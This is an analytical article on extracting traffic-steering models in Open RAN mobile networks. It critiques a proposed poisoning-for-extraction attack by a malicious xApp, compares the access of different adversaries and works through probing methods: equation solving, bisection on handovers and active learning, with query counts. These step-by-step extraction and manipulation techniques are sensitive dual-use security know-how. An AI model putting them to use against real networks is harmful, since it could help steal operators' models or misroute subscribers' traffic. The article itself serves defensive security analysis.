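# Poisoning-based extraction of traffic-steering models in mobile networks

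## What is a traffic-steering model, and what does it mean to extract one?

A mobile network covers its territory with overlapping cells, each the area that one set of radio equipment serves. When a phone can receive several cells, the network must choose which one carries the phone's traffic, and choose again as the phone moves and as other devices enter or leave the cells. Engineers call this task traffic steering, and a switch from one cell to another a handover. A traffic-steering model is fitted to network data and either makes the choice or supplies a forecast used to make it. Extracting such a model means building a copy of it, or recovering its parameters, from what an outsider can observe of it. In *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC*, Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues (2024) proposed doing this by altering the data that the model learns from and watching how its outputs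 change.

Steering does not require a learned model. In the conventional procedure, which Gonzalez Bermudez, Farreras and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for O-RAN Mobility Management*, set out as their baseline, the phone measures the signals of neighbouring cells and reports them to the base station that serves it. When the serving signal weakens and a neighbour's is stronger, the base station asks the neighbour to take the phone, receives a configuration in return and orders the switch. The usual trigger is a single inequality. In the notation of Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Driven Multi-Modal Adaptive Handover Control Optimization for O-RAN*, it is

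$$r_{c'} + \mathrm{CIO} > r_c + \mathrm{Hyst},$$

where $r_c$ is the signal strength of the serving cell and $r_{c'}$ that of the candidate. CIO is an offset by which the operator can favour or disfavour a cell. Hyst is a margin that stops phones from bouncing back and forth, and the inequality has to hold for a set time before anything happens. The rule is simple and robust, but it looks at signal strength alone, and the cell with the strongest signal may also be the most crowded.

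### The steering process in Open RAN

Open RAN (O-RAN) is a design for the radio part of a mobile network in which components from different suppliers connect through open interfaces. It adds two control platforms, each called a RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC). The near-real-time RIC acts within 10 milliseconds to 1 second and runs applications called xApps. The non-real-time RIC works over longer periods and runs rApps. Third parties can supply both kinds of application.

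The O-RAN Software Community, an open-source project that publishes a reference implementation, divides steering among five xApps, all on the near-real-time RIC. A monitoring xApp collects measurements from the base stations, covering signal strength and quality, data rates, and the share of each cell's radio resources in use. It writes them to the shared data layer (SDL), which xApps use to exchange measurements and results. An anomaly-detection xApp reads these records and identifies devices whose service has deteriorated. In the *Rogue Cell* testbed (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025), which is built on this software, the anomaly-detection xApp runs every 10 milliseconds and uses an isolation forest, a model that flags records that can be separated from the rest with only a few random splits of the data. It passes the list of devices to the steering xApp, which queries the throughput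 predictor for the data rate each device would get from each candidate cell.

According to the O-RAN Software Community's *QoE Predictor Overview*, that request contains only the device's identifier, and the reply contains a downlink and an uplink forecast for every cell. The predictor fetches the measurements itself, so someone trying to extract the model cannot put a chosen input in the request, as a customer of an online prediction service could. They would have to change the measurements instead. In the reference design, the predictor also runs only for devices that the anomaly detector has already flagged, so it makes no forecasts for most devices.

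What happens next depends on the policy, the operator's rules, which the non-real-time RIC sends to the steering xApp. The O-RAN Software Community's *User’s Guide* gives a policy with one parameter, a threshold of 5. It means that a device should move if the downlink rate in its serving cell is 5% below the rate in any neighbour. Write $\hat y_s$ for the forecast in the serving cell, $\hat y_c$ for the forecast in cell $c$ and $\tau$ for the threshold in per cent. The device moves when

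$$\hat y_s < \left(1 - \frac{\tau}{100}\right)\max_c \hat y_c .$$

The guide gives the example of a passenger on a train. The predictor returns downlink forecasts of 2,000,000 for the serving cell and 1,000,000 and 5,000,000 for two neighbours. The serving cell's forecast is well below 4,750,000, which is five per cent less than the best forecast, so the steering xApp requests a handover to the neighbour with the higher forecast. The request goes to the base station either directly or through a fifth xApp for radio control. If the serving cell's forecast had been 4,800,000, the passenger would have stayed in that cell, even though a better one was available.

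Prediction takes place on the near-real-time RIC, but training can take place elsewhere. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) lists five deployment scenarios for Open RAN, which differ in where the system prepares data, trains models and serves predictions. The choice depends on the learning task and how quickly a prediction is needed. Dayaratne and colleagues assume a split in which an rApp on the non-real-time RIC gathers long-term data, trains its model and generates policies, while the near-real-time RIC does the prediction. Actual software has not always divided the work this way. In "Cherry", the early release that Habler and colleagues examined, the management layer above the controllers did not yet exist for this use, and the design left data processing, training and prediction to the xApps.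 The O-RAN Software Community's *QoE Prediction assist xApp Overview* describes a newer variant in which the xApp no longer makes predictions and only passes requests to a separate model service. In Aizikovich and colleagues' work, the predictor fits a new model for each neighbouring cell, so training and prediction are hardly separate.

### A chain, and several kinds of model

"The model" is thus a loose phrase. What decides where a phone goes is a chain,

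$$d = g\big(f(x), \pi\big),$$

in which $x$ stands for the measurements, $f$ for the throughput predictor, $\pi$ for the policy, $g$ for the decision rule and $d$ for the cell that ends up serving the device. Dayaratne and colleagues put still more learning into the chain: their rApp derives the policy partly from a model of its own, and their steering xApp has another, which turns policies, anomaly reports, forecasts and measurements into an action.

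Anyone attempting extraction has to specify which link of the chain they are targeting, because the links are hard to tell apart from the final output alone. If a predictor overestimates every cell's rate by a factor of two, both sides of the inequality double and no decision changes, so an observer who sees only which cell serves each device cannot distinguish this predictor from an accurate one. A change in policy can also look like a change in the predictor. A device with a forecast of 4,300,000 in its serving cell and 5,000,000 in the best neighbour moves under a threshold of 5 but stays under a threshold of 20. If such devices stop moving, an observer cannot tell from that alone whether the predictor has changed or the operator has raised the threshold.

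Designs also differ in what sits in the place of $f$. Aizikovich and colleagues use time-series regression, specifically vector autoregression, which forecasts each quantity as a weighted sum of the recent values of all the quantities it tracks:

$$x_t = a + A_1 x_{t-1} + \dots + A_p x_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t .$$

The model uses recent measurements of the device and the candidate cell to forecast the service the device would get from that cell. Its parameters are the constants in $a$ and the weights in the matrices $A_1$ to $A_p$, so a model that uses only a handful of measurements has few parameters.

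Gonzalez Bermudez and colleagues instead use a graph neural network, which computes a description of each node in a graph from its own features and those of its neighbours. They represent the mobile network as a graph, with devices and cells as nodes and radio links as edges. The model takes features of users, cells and links as input and predicts the probability that each pair of device and cell will be connected. A tuned cut-off converts each probability into a yes or no. They tested two such models offline on a Huawei dataset of 100,000 users and 69,000 cells, starting from a subset of 10,000 users and 985 cells. In their proposed deployment, the model runs in an rApp, and an xApp turns its predictions into handover requests.

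In reinforcement learning the model learns which actions earn a high reward. Wadud and colleagues train theirs with proximal policy optimisation, a method that shifts the model towards better-than-expected actions in steps of limited size. The input consists of the device's mode of movement (one of seven, from pedestrian to train to drone), its predicted next position and the predicted signal strength from each cell; for a phone in reach of three cells that makes twelve numbers. The output is a probability for each candidate cell, from which an rApp draws up a ranking. An xApp then combines the ranking with live measurements and a check on load, and takes the final decision. Training happens offline, and its objective adds up

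$$\alpha\, w_u R - \beta H - \gamma P$$

over devices and time, where $R$ is throughput, $w_u$ the priority of the device, $H$ marks a handover and $P$ marks a ping-pong, a device sent back to the cell it has just left. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ express how the operator trades speed against stability.

Some steering systems are hybrids. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey, describes one system that feeds a neural traffic forecast into several cooperating reinforcement learners, and another in which an upper controller picks load thresholds while a lower one assigns traffic to 4G or 5G. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to QoSAware Load Balancing in 5G Cellular Networks* (2025) notes that many Open RAN steering studies still rely on rules or policies rather than learning. Extracting a rule with one threshold only requires finding one number, which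 hardly counts as model extraction.

### What a copy has to match

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between the possible aims of an extraction. Let $O$ be the target model and $\hat O$ the copy, which is often called a substitute model when the adversary has trained it on observed inputs and outputs of the target.

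An adversary who wants the same accuracy on the task tries to maximise

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_A}\big[\hat O(x) = y\big],$$

the probability that the copy gives the right answer $y$ for cases from the distribution $D_A$ that the task presents. Here $O(x)$ stands for the decision, such as the chosen cell. The copy need not resemble the target in any other way, and if it does better than the target, so much the better.

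An adversary who wants the same outputs tries to maximise fidelity,

$$\Pr_{x\sim D_F}\big[\hat O(x) = O(x)\big],$$

the share of inputs, from a stated distribution $D_F$, on which copy and target agree. Now the copy has to reproduce the target's mistakes. If a steering model picks the best cell in 90% of cases, a flawless copy has perfect accuracy and a fidelity of only 90%. The distribution matters just as much: a copy can agree with its target on nearly every ordinary weekday and part company with it when a stadium empties, and a fidelity figure from weekday data would not show it. For a throughput predictor, whose output is a rate and not a choice, "agree" needs a further definition, for instance that the two forecasts lie within some tolerance of each other. Jagielski and colleagues themselves consider only agreement of labels. The extreme case of fidelity, which they call functional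 equivalence, is agreement on every possible input.

Recovering the same parameters is a stricter goal still, and for many neural networks it is impossible because different parameters can produce identical outputs. In a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$ without changing the network's outputs. One can also reorder the units, or add one that never contributes. Observing inputs and outputs cannot distinguish between these versions, so an attacker limited to such observations can at best recover one of them, which may not be the original. But in a linear predictor whose inputs can vary independently, only one set of coefficients produces a given relation between input and output, so recovering the function means recovering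 the parameters.

Recovering the data used to train a model is a separate threat from extracting the model. Habler and colleagues distinguish model extraction from data reconstruction, which exposes training records, such as the times when a particular device had poor service, and from membership inference, which establishes whether a given record was in the training set. Those two attacks first harm subscribers, whose movements and habits the records contain, whereas extraction takes something from the operator or the supplier of the xApp. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a faithful copy of a model makes membership inference easier, but even a perfect copy of a steering model need not contain any subscriber's records.

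### Poisoning and evasion

Data poisoning and evasion both involve deliberate changes to data, or perturbations. Poisoning alters or adds to the data on which a model will train, whereas evasion alters an input to a trained model so that its output is wrong. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) describes a steering xApp that relies on a neural forecast of cell load. After poisoning, the model could predict congestion in lightly loaded cells, causing the xApp to send devices to cells that are already overloaded. An evasion attack might cause the same bad handover, but it would not change the model, which would behave normally once the false input stopped.

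Evasion and poisoning are harder to separate in Open RAN than their definitions suggest. Habler and colleagues note that operators retrain steering models on collected data to keep them accurate, and that manipulated signals enter the repository along with genuine ones. A false measurement can therefore distort a current forecast, which is evasion, and later distort the model's parameters at the next retraining, which is poisoning. If an account of an attack mentions only altered data in the repository, readers can't tell which of the two the attack relies on. Neither term implies extraction. Attackers who use poisoning or evasion usually want the model to make errors, whereas an attacker trying to extract the model would use the perturbation to probe it and might prefer not to disrupt anyone's service.

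### Why anyone would want a copy

Jagielski and colleagues name two motives, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants to avoid the cost of designing a model, collecting data and training. Dayaratne and colleagues apply this to steering and warn that an operator whose model has been copied would lose its competitive advantage. That depends on how much advantage the model gives and whether it is useful elsewhere. A regression fitted to one device and one neighbouring cell is worth very little in another city. A trained policy like that of Wadud and colleagues would contain more that a thief could use, including the operator's chosen balance between speed and stability. In their own simulation of 100 users, however, its average throughput of 77.1 megabits per second was not statistically distinguishable from the 74.1 of the plain signal-strength rule, and neither produced any ping-pong. Its handover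 rate was lower, at 0.036 against 0.096. A rival supplier might pay for an improvement of that kind, but the motive for theft looks modest.

Reconnaissance is the more convincing motive. An adversary with a copy can test false measurements on it as often as needed, with no risk of detection, and send the network only those that work. In the attack by Aizikovich and colleagues, the adversary runs one of the cells and earns money for each device it serves. It trains a substitute for the throughput predictor, uses it to find small changes to its own reports that raise its forecast, and only then sends the altered reports. This requires fidelity to the target, including its errors, on slightly altered measurements close to the point at which a device changes cell. The copy does not have to steer well or match the target on everyday traffic. In this threat model, the malicious cell must also know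 which approach to steering the network uses before it can train a substitute.

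## What attack has been proposed, and what access does it need?

Dayaratne and colleagues assume a different adversary, a malicious xApp running on the operator's near-real-time RIC. They also list fake base-station components, fake user devices and jammers, but set these aside because an xApp costs far less to deploy. They expect some malicious xApps to get past an operator's checks, just as malicious apps get into phone app stores. They assume that the xApp can read from and write to the SDL, and that it can subscribe to base-station functions and send control signals over E2, the interface between the near-real-time RIC and the base stations. To support these assumptions, they cite earlier attack research and a study in which the O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that writes the specifications, noted a lack of authentication or authorisation for the databases.

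The attack assumes a lot of access. An xApp that can send control signals to base stations could move devices between cells without understanding the steering model, so a copy of the model would help it mainly with theft or with making its interference look like normal steering. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) assumes somewhat less access. Its malicious xApp may have legitimate write access to parts of the SDL, and it gets more only where the operator has set permissions too loosely.

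### Scraping, poisoning and the procedure behind them

Dayaratne and colleagues describe two ways to extract the model. "Scraping for Extraction" requires only read access. The xApp collects training data, if the SDL holds any, or the user data the model processes in live operation. It then tries to learn from this data which features the model uses and how they relate to its throughput predictions and steering policies.

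"Poisoning for Extraction" also requires write access. According to its description, the adversary follows an earlier procedure, "Poisoning for Inference", observes how the steering model reacts to manipulated inputs "during the learning process", and can infer details of the model's logic by analysing its outputs for the perturbed data points.

Poisoning for Inference is a form of membership inference. The xApp picks a user and either adds fabricated records about that user to the SDL or changes existing ones. It then watches the steering output, such as predicted throughput or generated policies, to determine whether training uses that user's data. Dayaratne and colleagues expect the perturbation to push the output well away from the training data distribution.

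The output can also change for a reason other than training. A throughput predictor reads current measurements for every forecast, so if the xApp halves a device's recorded signal quality, the forecast will probably change at once, even if the supplier trained the model years ago on data from another city. To isolate the effect of training, the xApp would have to restore the records, wait for the operator to retrain, and check whether the forecasts still differed from the old ones, a step the published procedure doesn't include. Even with this step, the xApp would learn only that the operator trains on data written now, not whether the model had already trained on a particular past record.

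Extraction also requires much more information than membership inference, which has a yes-or-no answer. Even a simple linear predictor with 20 unknown coefficients and no noise requires an adversary with no other knowledge of the coefficients to observe the outputs for 20 independent inputs. Dayaratne and colleagues give no algorithm for choosing the perturbations, no estimate of how many queries the adversary would need, and no experiment. They also don't specify which model the adversary would extract. They assume an unspecified "AI/ML oracle" spread over both controllers and the management layer above them, so "the TS model" (TS for traffic steering) could mean the model in the steering rApp, the one in the steering xApp or the throughput predictor.

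In their follow-up, *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025), Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues again assume a malicious xApp with read and write access to the SDL, but here it is used to hide an attack on the network from an anomaly detector. The xApp replaces letters in stored control messages with look-alike characters from other alphabets. The researchers altered 5 messages in a set of 1,016 and tested ten autoencoders, which learn to reproduce normal messages and flag any that they reproduce badly. All ten crashed at the first altered message. A large language model processed every message but detected attacks poorly, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) between 0.087 and 0.319. An observer could infer from a crash that the detector cannot encode a certain character, but the researchers did not try to reconstruct a detector from such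 clues. *From Description to Detection* (2025) considers the same kind of substitution, again as a way to evade detection.

Gajjar and colleagues come closer to testing Poisoning for Extraction. Their malicious app first trains a substitute model on the inputs and hard labels it observes, and only then perturbs anything. This is scraping in Dayaratne and colleagues' terms, and the targets are an interference classifier and a power-saving rApp, not a steering model. Neither this work nor the follow-up tests the attack itself, though a test may have appeared elsewhere.

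### Three readings of the proposal

The two sentences could describe three different attacks. Here $T$ denotes the training data, $\theta = \mathrm{train}(T)$ the trained parameters, and $f_\theta$ the model with those parameters.

The adversary might probe a fixed model by changing an input from $x$ to $x+\delta$, observing $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ and repeating this until it can predict the outputs. The phrase about outputs for perturbed data points fits this reading. So does the only work that Dayaratne and colleagues cite for model extraction, which connects it with active learning, where a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Probing a fixed model is not strictly poisoning, but Open RAN researchers use the word loosely. Gajjar and colleagues, for example, describe their own evasion attacks as data poisoning through access to inference data.

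Alternatively, the adversary might change the training data from $T$ to $T'$ and compare the model before and after retraining. It would look at

$$f_{\theta'}(x) - f_\theta(x), \qquad \theta' = \mathrm{train}(T'),$$

for inputs $x$ that it has left alone. "During the learning process" points to this reading. The difference shows how training responds to a change in the data, which need not reveal much about what the current model computes elsewhere.

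The adversary might also choose poison $P$ that makes the trained model easier to copy. If $\hat f_P$ is the best copy that it can build from a fixed number of observations, and $\theta_P = \mathrm{train}(T \cup P)$, then it wants to find

$$\max_P \; \Pr_{x\sim D_F}\big[\hat f_P(x) = f_{\theta_P}(x)\big].$$

The name "Poisoning for Extraction" suggests that the poisoning is meant to make the model leak more, although this isn't in either sentence. If the attack succeeded, the copy would match the poisoned model, not the operator's original.

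These interpretations of the attack require different access. To probe a fixed model, the adversary must alter the model's inputs at prediction time. The before-and-after comparison and the search for leak-inducing poison both require changing the training set and retraining the model. Habler and colleagues distinguish access to the processed training set from access to raw data, and list the former as a requirement for the poisoning attacks they review. In their account of the pipeline, a data host validates the raw records and prepares the training set. A validity check may therefore remove an altered measurement, or averaging may reduce the alteration, before any model trains on it.

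### Do altered records reach the training set?

In Dayaratne and colleagues' design, changes that a malicious xApp makes to the SDL do not reach the steering rApp, at least not directly. The measurements in the SDL arrive over E2, but the rApp gathers its data over O1, a separate interface that links the base stations to the management layer. Changing a record in the SDL does not change the O1 data, so the rApp still trains on correct measurements. The rApp also generates its policies from the O1 data, so the xApp cannot probe the finished model by writing to the SDL either.

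An adversary could still influence the rApp indirectly. If false records in the SDL cause a bad handover, the base stations will accurately report the resulting congestion over O1, and the rApp may learn from those reports. But the adversary would have to disrupt real service to do this, and it could not choose which records enter the training set.

The throughput predictor and the anomaly detector both read from the SDL, so altered records affect their predictions and would also affect the steering xApp's own model through them. Dayaratne and colleagues do not specify where any of these xApps get their training data, and the source varies in existing software.

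The anomaly detector in the reference software trains on stored measurements, apparently only once. According to *ric-app-ad*, the xApp's project page from the O-RAN Software Community (O-RAN SC), the detector first looks for a saved model. If it finds none, it reads past measurements from a database, trains on them, and saves the result. It then reads live data every half second and looks for anomalies. An attacker would thus have to get false records into the database before the first training run, and the routine includes no later retraining that would allow a comparison. The database is InfluxDB, a time-series store, and the page does not mention the SDL. If an operator manages permissions for InfluxDB and the SDL separately, write access to the SDL would not be enough.

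For the throughput predictor, the testbed of Aizikovich and colleagues represents the opposite extreme. Because the predictor there refits its regression for every forecast, a false measurement changes both the coefficients and the values to which the model applies them. A one-variable version without a constant shows the effect. Suppose that the last three measurements are 100, 100 and 100, and that the model forecasts each value as $a$ times the one before. Least squares gives $a = 1$ and a forecast of 100. If an adversary changes the last measurement to 120, the refitted coefficient is

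$$a = \frac{100\cdot 100 + 100\cdot 120}{100^2 + 100^2} = 1.1,$$

and the forecast becomes $1.1 \times 120 = 132$. A fixed model with $a = 1$ would have forecast 120. Of the total change of 32, the altered input accounts for 20 and the refitting for 12.

A system like this has no fixed model for an adversary to probe, because the coefficients last for only one request. The adversary would instead want to learn the method, the choice of measurements and the length of history that the predictor uses. A malicious xApp that knows these and can read the same database can fit the same regression itself, so it does not need to poison any records.

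Other designs train the predictor outside the near-real-time RIC. According to its documentation, O-RAN SC's machine-learning framework can take training data from a data service of the non-real-time RIC or from a standalone InfluxDB. Changes to the SDL would not normally appear in the data service, and they would appear in InfluxDB only if the operator copied SDL records into it. In O-RAN SC's *Installation Guide*, the user fills InfluxDB by uploading data with a script, so a live perturbation would never reach training in that set-up.

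Habler and colleagues' survey of deployments supports the same conclusion. They list what an adversary could access by compromising the software infrastructure of the near-real-time RIC, which gives far more control than one malicious xApp has. Even then, the adversary could access the training data in only one of their five deployment scenarios.

### Other adversaries and what they can see

To extract a model, an adversary who can write to the SDL must also be able to observe a response. Dayaratne and colleagues name predicted throughput and steering policies as the outputs to watch, but read access to the SDL may reveal neither. In the design documented by the O-RAN Software Community, the predictor sends its forecasts to the steering xApp in direct messages, while the anomaly detector writes its results to the database. Apart from those results, a malicious xApp might see only which cell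 serves a device in later measurements. This amounts to a hard label that also depends on the steering policy. Dayaratne and colleagues also discuss weaknesses in the messaging between xApps, but as separate attacks.

A malicious cell is more limited. Aizikovich and colleagues assume it can falsify its own reports, but they do not list access to the forecasts among its capabilities. The cell can presumably see which devices it gains and loses.

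An attacker who controls a user device has even less access. Habler and colleagues assume that this attacker can change the device's behaviour and the measurements it sends, knows the model's general task, and sees how the model's decisions affect the device. An attacker with several devices can test more situations but still sees only cell assignments.

Gajjar and colleagues also consider adversaries outside the network's control system. An operator can supply analytics about the radio network to authorised outside subscribers through an interface called Y1. A malicious subscriber could train a substitute model on these data, but it would also need a radio transmitter to alter the measurements. Gajjar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a subscriber passed analytics to a jammer, which adapted its interference to the traffic.

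| Adversary | What it can alter | What it can see | Do its data reach prediction? | Do its data reach training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious xApp | Any record in the SDL; base-station settings through control signals | Records in the SDL; forecasts and policies only if the platform exposes them | Yes for the predictor and anomaly detector; not directly for the steering rApp | Only for models that train on the same store |
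| Malicious cell | Its own reports | Devices that it gains and loses | Yes | Yes in the testbed, where the predictor refits for each forecast |
| User device | Its own measurements and behaviour | Which cell serves it | Yes, if the model uses those measurements | Yes, if the operator retrains on them |
| Outside subscriber to analytics | Nothing through the subscription; radio conditions if it has a transmitter | The analytics that the operator supplies | Only through radio interference | Only through radio interference, if the operator retrains on the affected data |

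The malicious xApp has the widest access in this comparison, but it may be worse placed than a cell or a device to influence the steering rApp, because it alters data after they reach the near-real-time RIC. A cell that falsifies its counters at the source could affect both the E2 and the O1 data, and so could a device whose measurements feed into those counters. Radio interference changes the conditions themselves, which the base stations then report correctly on both interfaces. These adversaries can reach the training data, but they see little more of the model than its decisions.

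Another rApp would be a more natural choice than an xApp for attacking the steering rApp. In *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface*, Riggio (2026) describes how rApps obtain O1 data through the non-real-time RIC's services, and warns that a malicious rApp could misreport performance or bias the data used to train models there. Such an rApp would have the access to training that Dayaratne and colleagues' xApp lacks, although the attacker in Riggio's scenario aims to worsen the operator's policies, not to copy the model behind them.

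## How can perturbed inputs reveal a model that is not changing?

Suppose that an operator trains a throughput predictor offline, deploys it and leaves it alone for a month. An adversary who alters the predictor's inputs during that month faces a fixed function and has to work out which one it is. Take a predictor with two inputs, the signal $s$ from a candidate cell in decibels (dB) and the cell's load $l$, which runs from 0 for an empty cell to 1 for a full one. It forecasts a rate in megabits per second:

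$$T = 20 + 1.5s - 30l .$$

Each extra decibel adds 1.5 to the forecast, and a full cell's forecast is 30 lower than an empty cell's with the same signal. The adversary knows that the formula is linear but does not know the three numbers in it.

### Watching and intervening

An adversary who only watches may learn nothing, however long it watches. A cell with a strong signal tends to attract more devices, so signal and load often rise together. If load always equals $s/20$, then

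$$T = 20 + 1.5s - 30\cdot\frac{s}{20} = 20,$$

and the observer sees a forecast of 20 every time. The obvious conclusion, that neither input matters, is wrong about both. The same records fit every predictor of the form $T = 20 + k(s - 20l)$, from the constant one with $k = 0$ to the true one with $k = 1.5$, and another thousand records of this kind would not narrow the choice.

In a real network the load would sometimes deviate from $s/20$, and the observer could estimate the load coefficient only from those deviations. Let $v$ be their standard deviation, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the variation in the forecast due to inputs the observer cannot see. After $n$ observations, the estimate of the coefficient has a standard error of roughly $\sigma/(v\sqrt{n})$. With $\sigma = 0.6$ and $v = 0.02$, the observer needs about 900 observations to reduce that error to 1. An adversary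 who sets the recorded load and spreads its values ten times as widely needs about 9 observations.

If nothing else varies, three forecasts are enough to find both coefficients and the constant. At $s = 10$ and $l = 0.5$, the forecast is 20. Raising the signal to 11 with the load unchanged gives 21.5, so the signal coefficient is 1.5. Returning the signal to 10 and raising the load to 0.6 gives 17, a drop of 3 for a load increase of 0.1, so the load coefficient is −30. The constant is then $20 - 1.5\cdot 10 + 30\cdot 0.5 = 20$.

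These probes cannot confirm that the predictor is linear. An extra term such as $c(s-10)(l-0.5)$ would leave all three forecasts unchanged, because at least one bracket is zero in each probe. A fourth probe that changes both inputs, to $s = 11$ and $l = 0.6$, provides a check. The linear formula gives 18.5 there, and any other forecast would mean that the effect of signal depends on load.

A malicious xApp with write access to the SDL could make such changes by overwriting one stored measurement at a time. A user device cannot set a cell's load, but its owner can stand in the same spot at noon and at midnight, when the signal is about the same but the load differs. This method is slower and less exact, though it still keeps the two inputs from changing together.

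### Solving for the parameters

The step from three unknowns to many is short. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, the work that Dayaratne and colleagues cite for model extraction, give the general rule. A linear regression with $d$ inputs has $d+1$ parameters. An adversary who obtains forecasts for $d+1$ inputs can write down one equation for each,

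$$a_0 + a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d = y,$$

and solve for the parameters exactly, provided that the equations are linearly independent, meaning that none of them follows from the others. The passive records above fail this condition. In every one of them the load is a twentieth of the signal, so no three of them yield three independent equations.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, had already applied the method to commercial prediction services. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which outputs a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. Taking $\ln(p/(1-p))$ turns each output back into a linear equation. Extraction took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies made the same decision as their targets on every tested input. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters can't be solved directly in this way, so the researchers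 adjusted the copy's parameters numerically until its outputs fitted those they had collected. With 1,112 queries, each returning five probabilities, the copy agreed with the target on 94.32% of inputs drawn uniformly from the input space. With 11,125 queries, agreement rose to 99.99%, though recovering larger networks exactly is much harder.

Equation solving requires the adversary to know the form of the model. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, lists a known architecture among the method's conditions. It also mentions a successful use on support-vector regression, which outputs a number, as a throughput forecast does, rather than a class. An adversary who is unsure of the form can use the "extract-and-test" approach described by Tramèr and colleagues, fitting each plausible form in turn and checking it against held-back answers. The adversary can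 reuse the same answers for every form, so a wrong guess takes computing time but no further queries. The fourth probe in the two-input example is a check of this kind.

Some predictors have no slopes to measure. A regression tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether the load exceeds 0.7, and returns one fixed number for each final branch. As an input changes, the forecast stays flat and then jumps. Tramèr and colleagues used the returned number to identify the branch, and searched along each input for the values at which the branch changed. For a tree with 49 final branches, 5,966 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on every tested input. When they could also leave inputs blank, they needed 1,788 queries.

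A further difficulty is that an Open RAN adversary typically alters raw measurements, while the predictor may work with averages or with signal levels grouped into bands. If 10 and 11 dB fall into the same band, the probe at 11 still returns 20, and the adversary wrongly concludes that signal has no effect. Tramèr and colleagues use the term "indirect queries" for probes whose inputs are processed before reaching the model. Amazon's service grouped numerical inputs into bands by default, so the researchers first searched for the edges of the bands and then solved the equations. The whole procedure took 1,485 queries for a model trained on census records.

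### When only the handover is visible

Many of the adversaries in the Open RAN threat models would see only which cell serves a device, not the forecasts. Suppose a simplified policy in which the device moves to the candidate cell once $T$ reaches 24. At a load of 0.5, the condition is $5 + 1.5s \ge 24$, so the device moves when the signal is at least 12.67 dB.

The adversary can find this boundary by bisection, which tests the middle of the range and discards the half that cannot contain the boundary. If the signal can lie anywhere from 0 to 32 dB, the first probe is at 16, and the device moves. It then stays at 8 and 12, moves at 14 and 13, stays at 12.5, moves at 12.75 and stays at 12.625, so the boundary lies between 12.625 and 12.75. These eight probes narrow the range from 32 dB to $32/2^8 = 0.125$ dB, whereas working upwards in steps of 0.125 dB could take up to 255 probes.

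A second search at a load of 0.6 finds the boundary at 14.67 dB. Offsetting an extra 0.1 of load takes 2 dB more signal, so the load coefficient must be 20 times the signal coefficient, with the opposite sign. This ratio is more precise when the two loads are farther apart. If the adversary takes the middle of each final interval, each boundary may be off by 0.0625 dB, and the ratio by as much as 1.25. Searching at loads of 0.1 and 0.9 also takes 16 probes but reduces the possible error to about 0.16.

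What the adversary cannot find this way is the scale. Every decision follows from the single condition

$$s - 20l \ge 2.67,$$

and a predictor with the formula $40 + 3s - 60l$ and a threshold of 48 makes exactly the same decisions. Even knowing that the threshold is 24 does not help, since $21.33 + s - 20l$ reaches 24 at the same points as the true formula. A change of policy would help. If the operator raises the threshold from 24 to 27, the boundary at a load of 0.5 moves from 12.67 to 14.67 dB. An adversary who knows both thresholds can work out that 2 dB are worth 3 megabits per second, which gives the missing coefficient of 1.5. For an adversary who wants only to know which false measurement will attract a device, the scale is unnecessary anyway.

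The number of probes grows in proportion to the number of inputs. It takes $d$ suitably placed points to determine the boundary of a linear decision rule with $d$ inputs, so a rule with 20 inputs requires about 160 probes at the precision above, compared with 21 if the forecasts are visible. Tramèr and colleagues found a larger gap because they aimed for greater precision. Their line searches on models that returned only a decision took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving.

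Bisection is less reliable with real handovers than in theory. The operator sets a margin to stop devices bouncing between cells, so a device that has moved does not return at the same signal level, and the adversary has to get it back to the original cell before each new probe. A wrong answer also spoils the rest of the search, because bisection then discards the half that contains the boundary. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, all eight are right only 43% of the time. Asking each question five times and taking the majority raises this to 93%, but takes 40 probes.

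Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that majority voting works whenever the chance of a wrong answer stays below one half for every input. In their experiments, extracting a model with 64 inputs took 900 queries when it returned its true answers. When it returned wrong answers at random 40% of the time, a noise-tolerant algorithm took 36,546 queries. Their proof assumes independent errors, but errors in a mobile network often have a lasting cause. If a neighbouring cell stays crowded for an hour, for example, repeating a probe within that hour repeats the error.

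### Choosing the next probe

Bisection is a simple case of active learning. A passive learner cannot choose its examples, so it has to wait for some that fall near the boundary. The number of examples needed to misclassify at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$ for a passive learner and as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for bisection. For an error of one in a thousand, a passive learner needs about a thousand examples and bisection about ten.

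Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that extraction corresponds to query synthesis, a branch of active learning in which the learner may invent any input, even one that never occurs in practice. Any query synthesis algorithm can therefore serve as an extraction attack with the same number of queries, because the adversary can run it with the target model supplying the labels. In the other branch, the learner can only pick from examples that arise naturally. A malicious xApp that writes its own records is close to query synthesis, although an implausible record might fail a validity check. A user device is closer to the second branch, because the attacker has to find a place and time with the right conditions for each test.

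For models whose decision boundary is not straight, the adversary usually works in rounds. It queries the target on some random inputs and trains a first copy on the answers. It then finds the inputs about which the copy is least certain, which lie near the copy's boundary. It queries the target on those, retrains the copy, and repeats until it reaches its query limit. On linear models that returned only decisions, Tramèr and colleagues needed 827 queries on average to train a copy that matched the target on over 99% of tested inputs.

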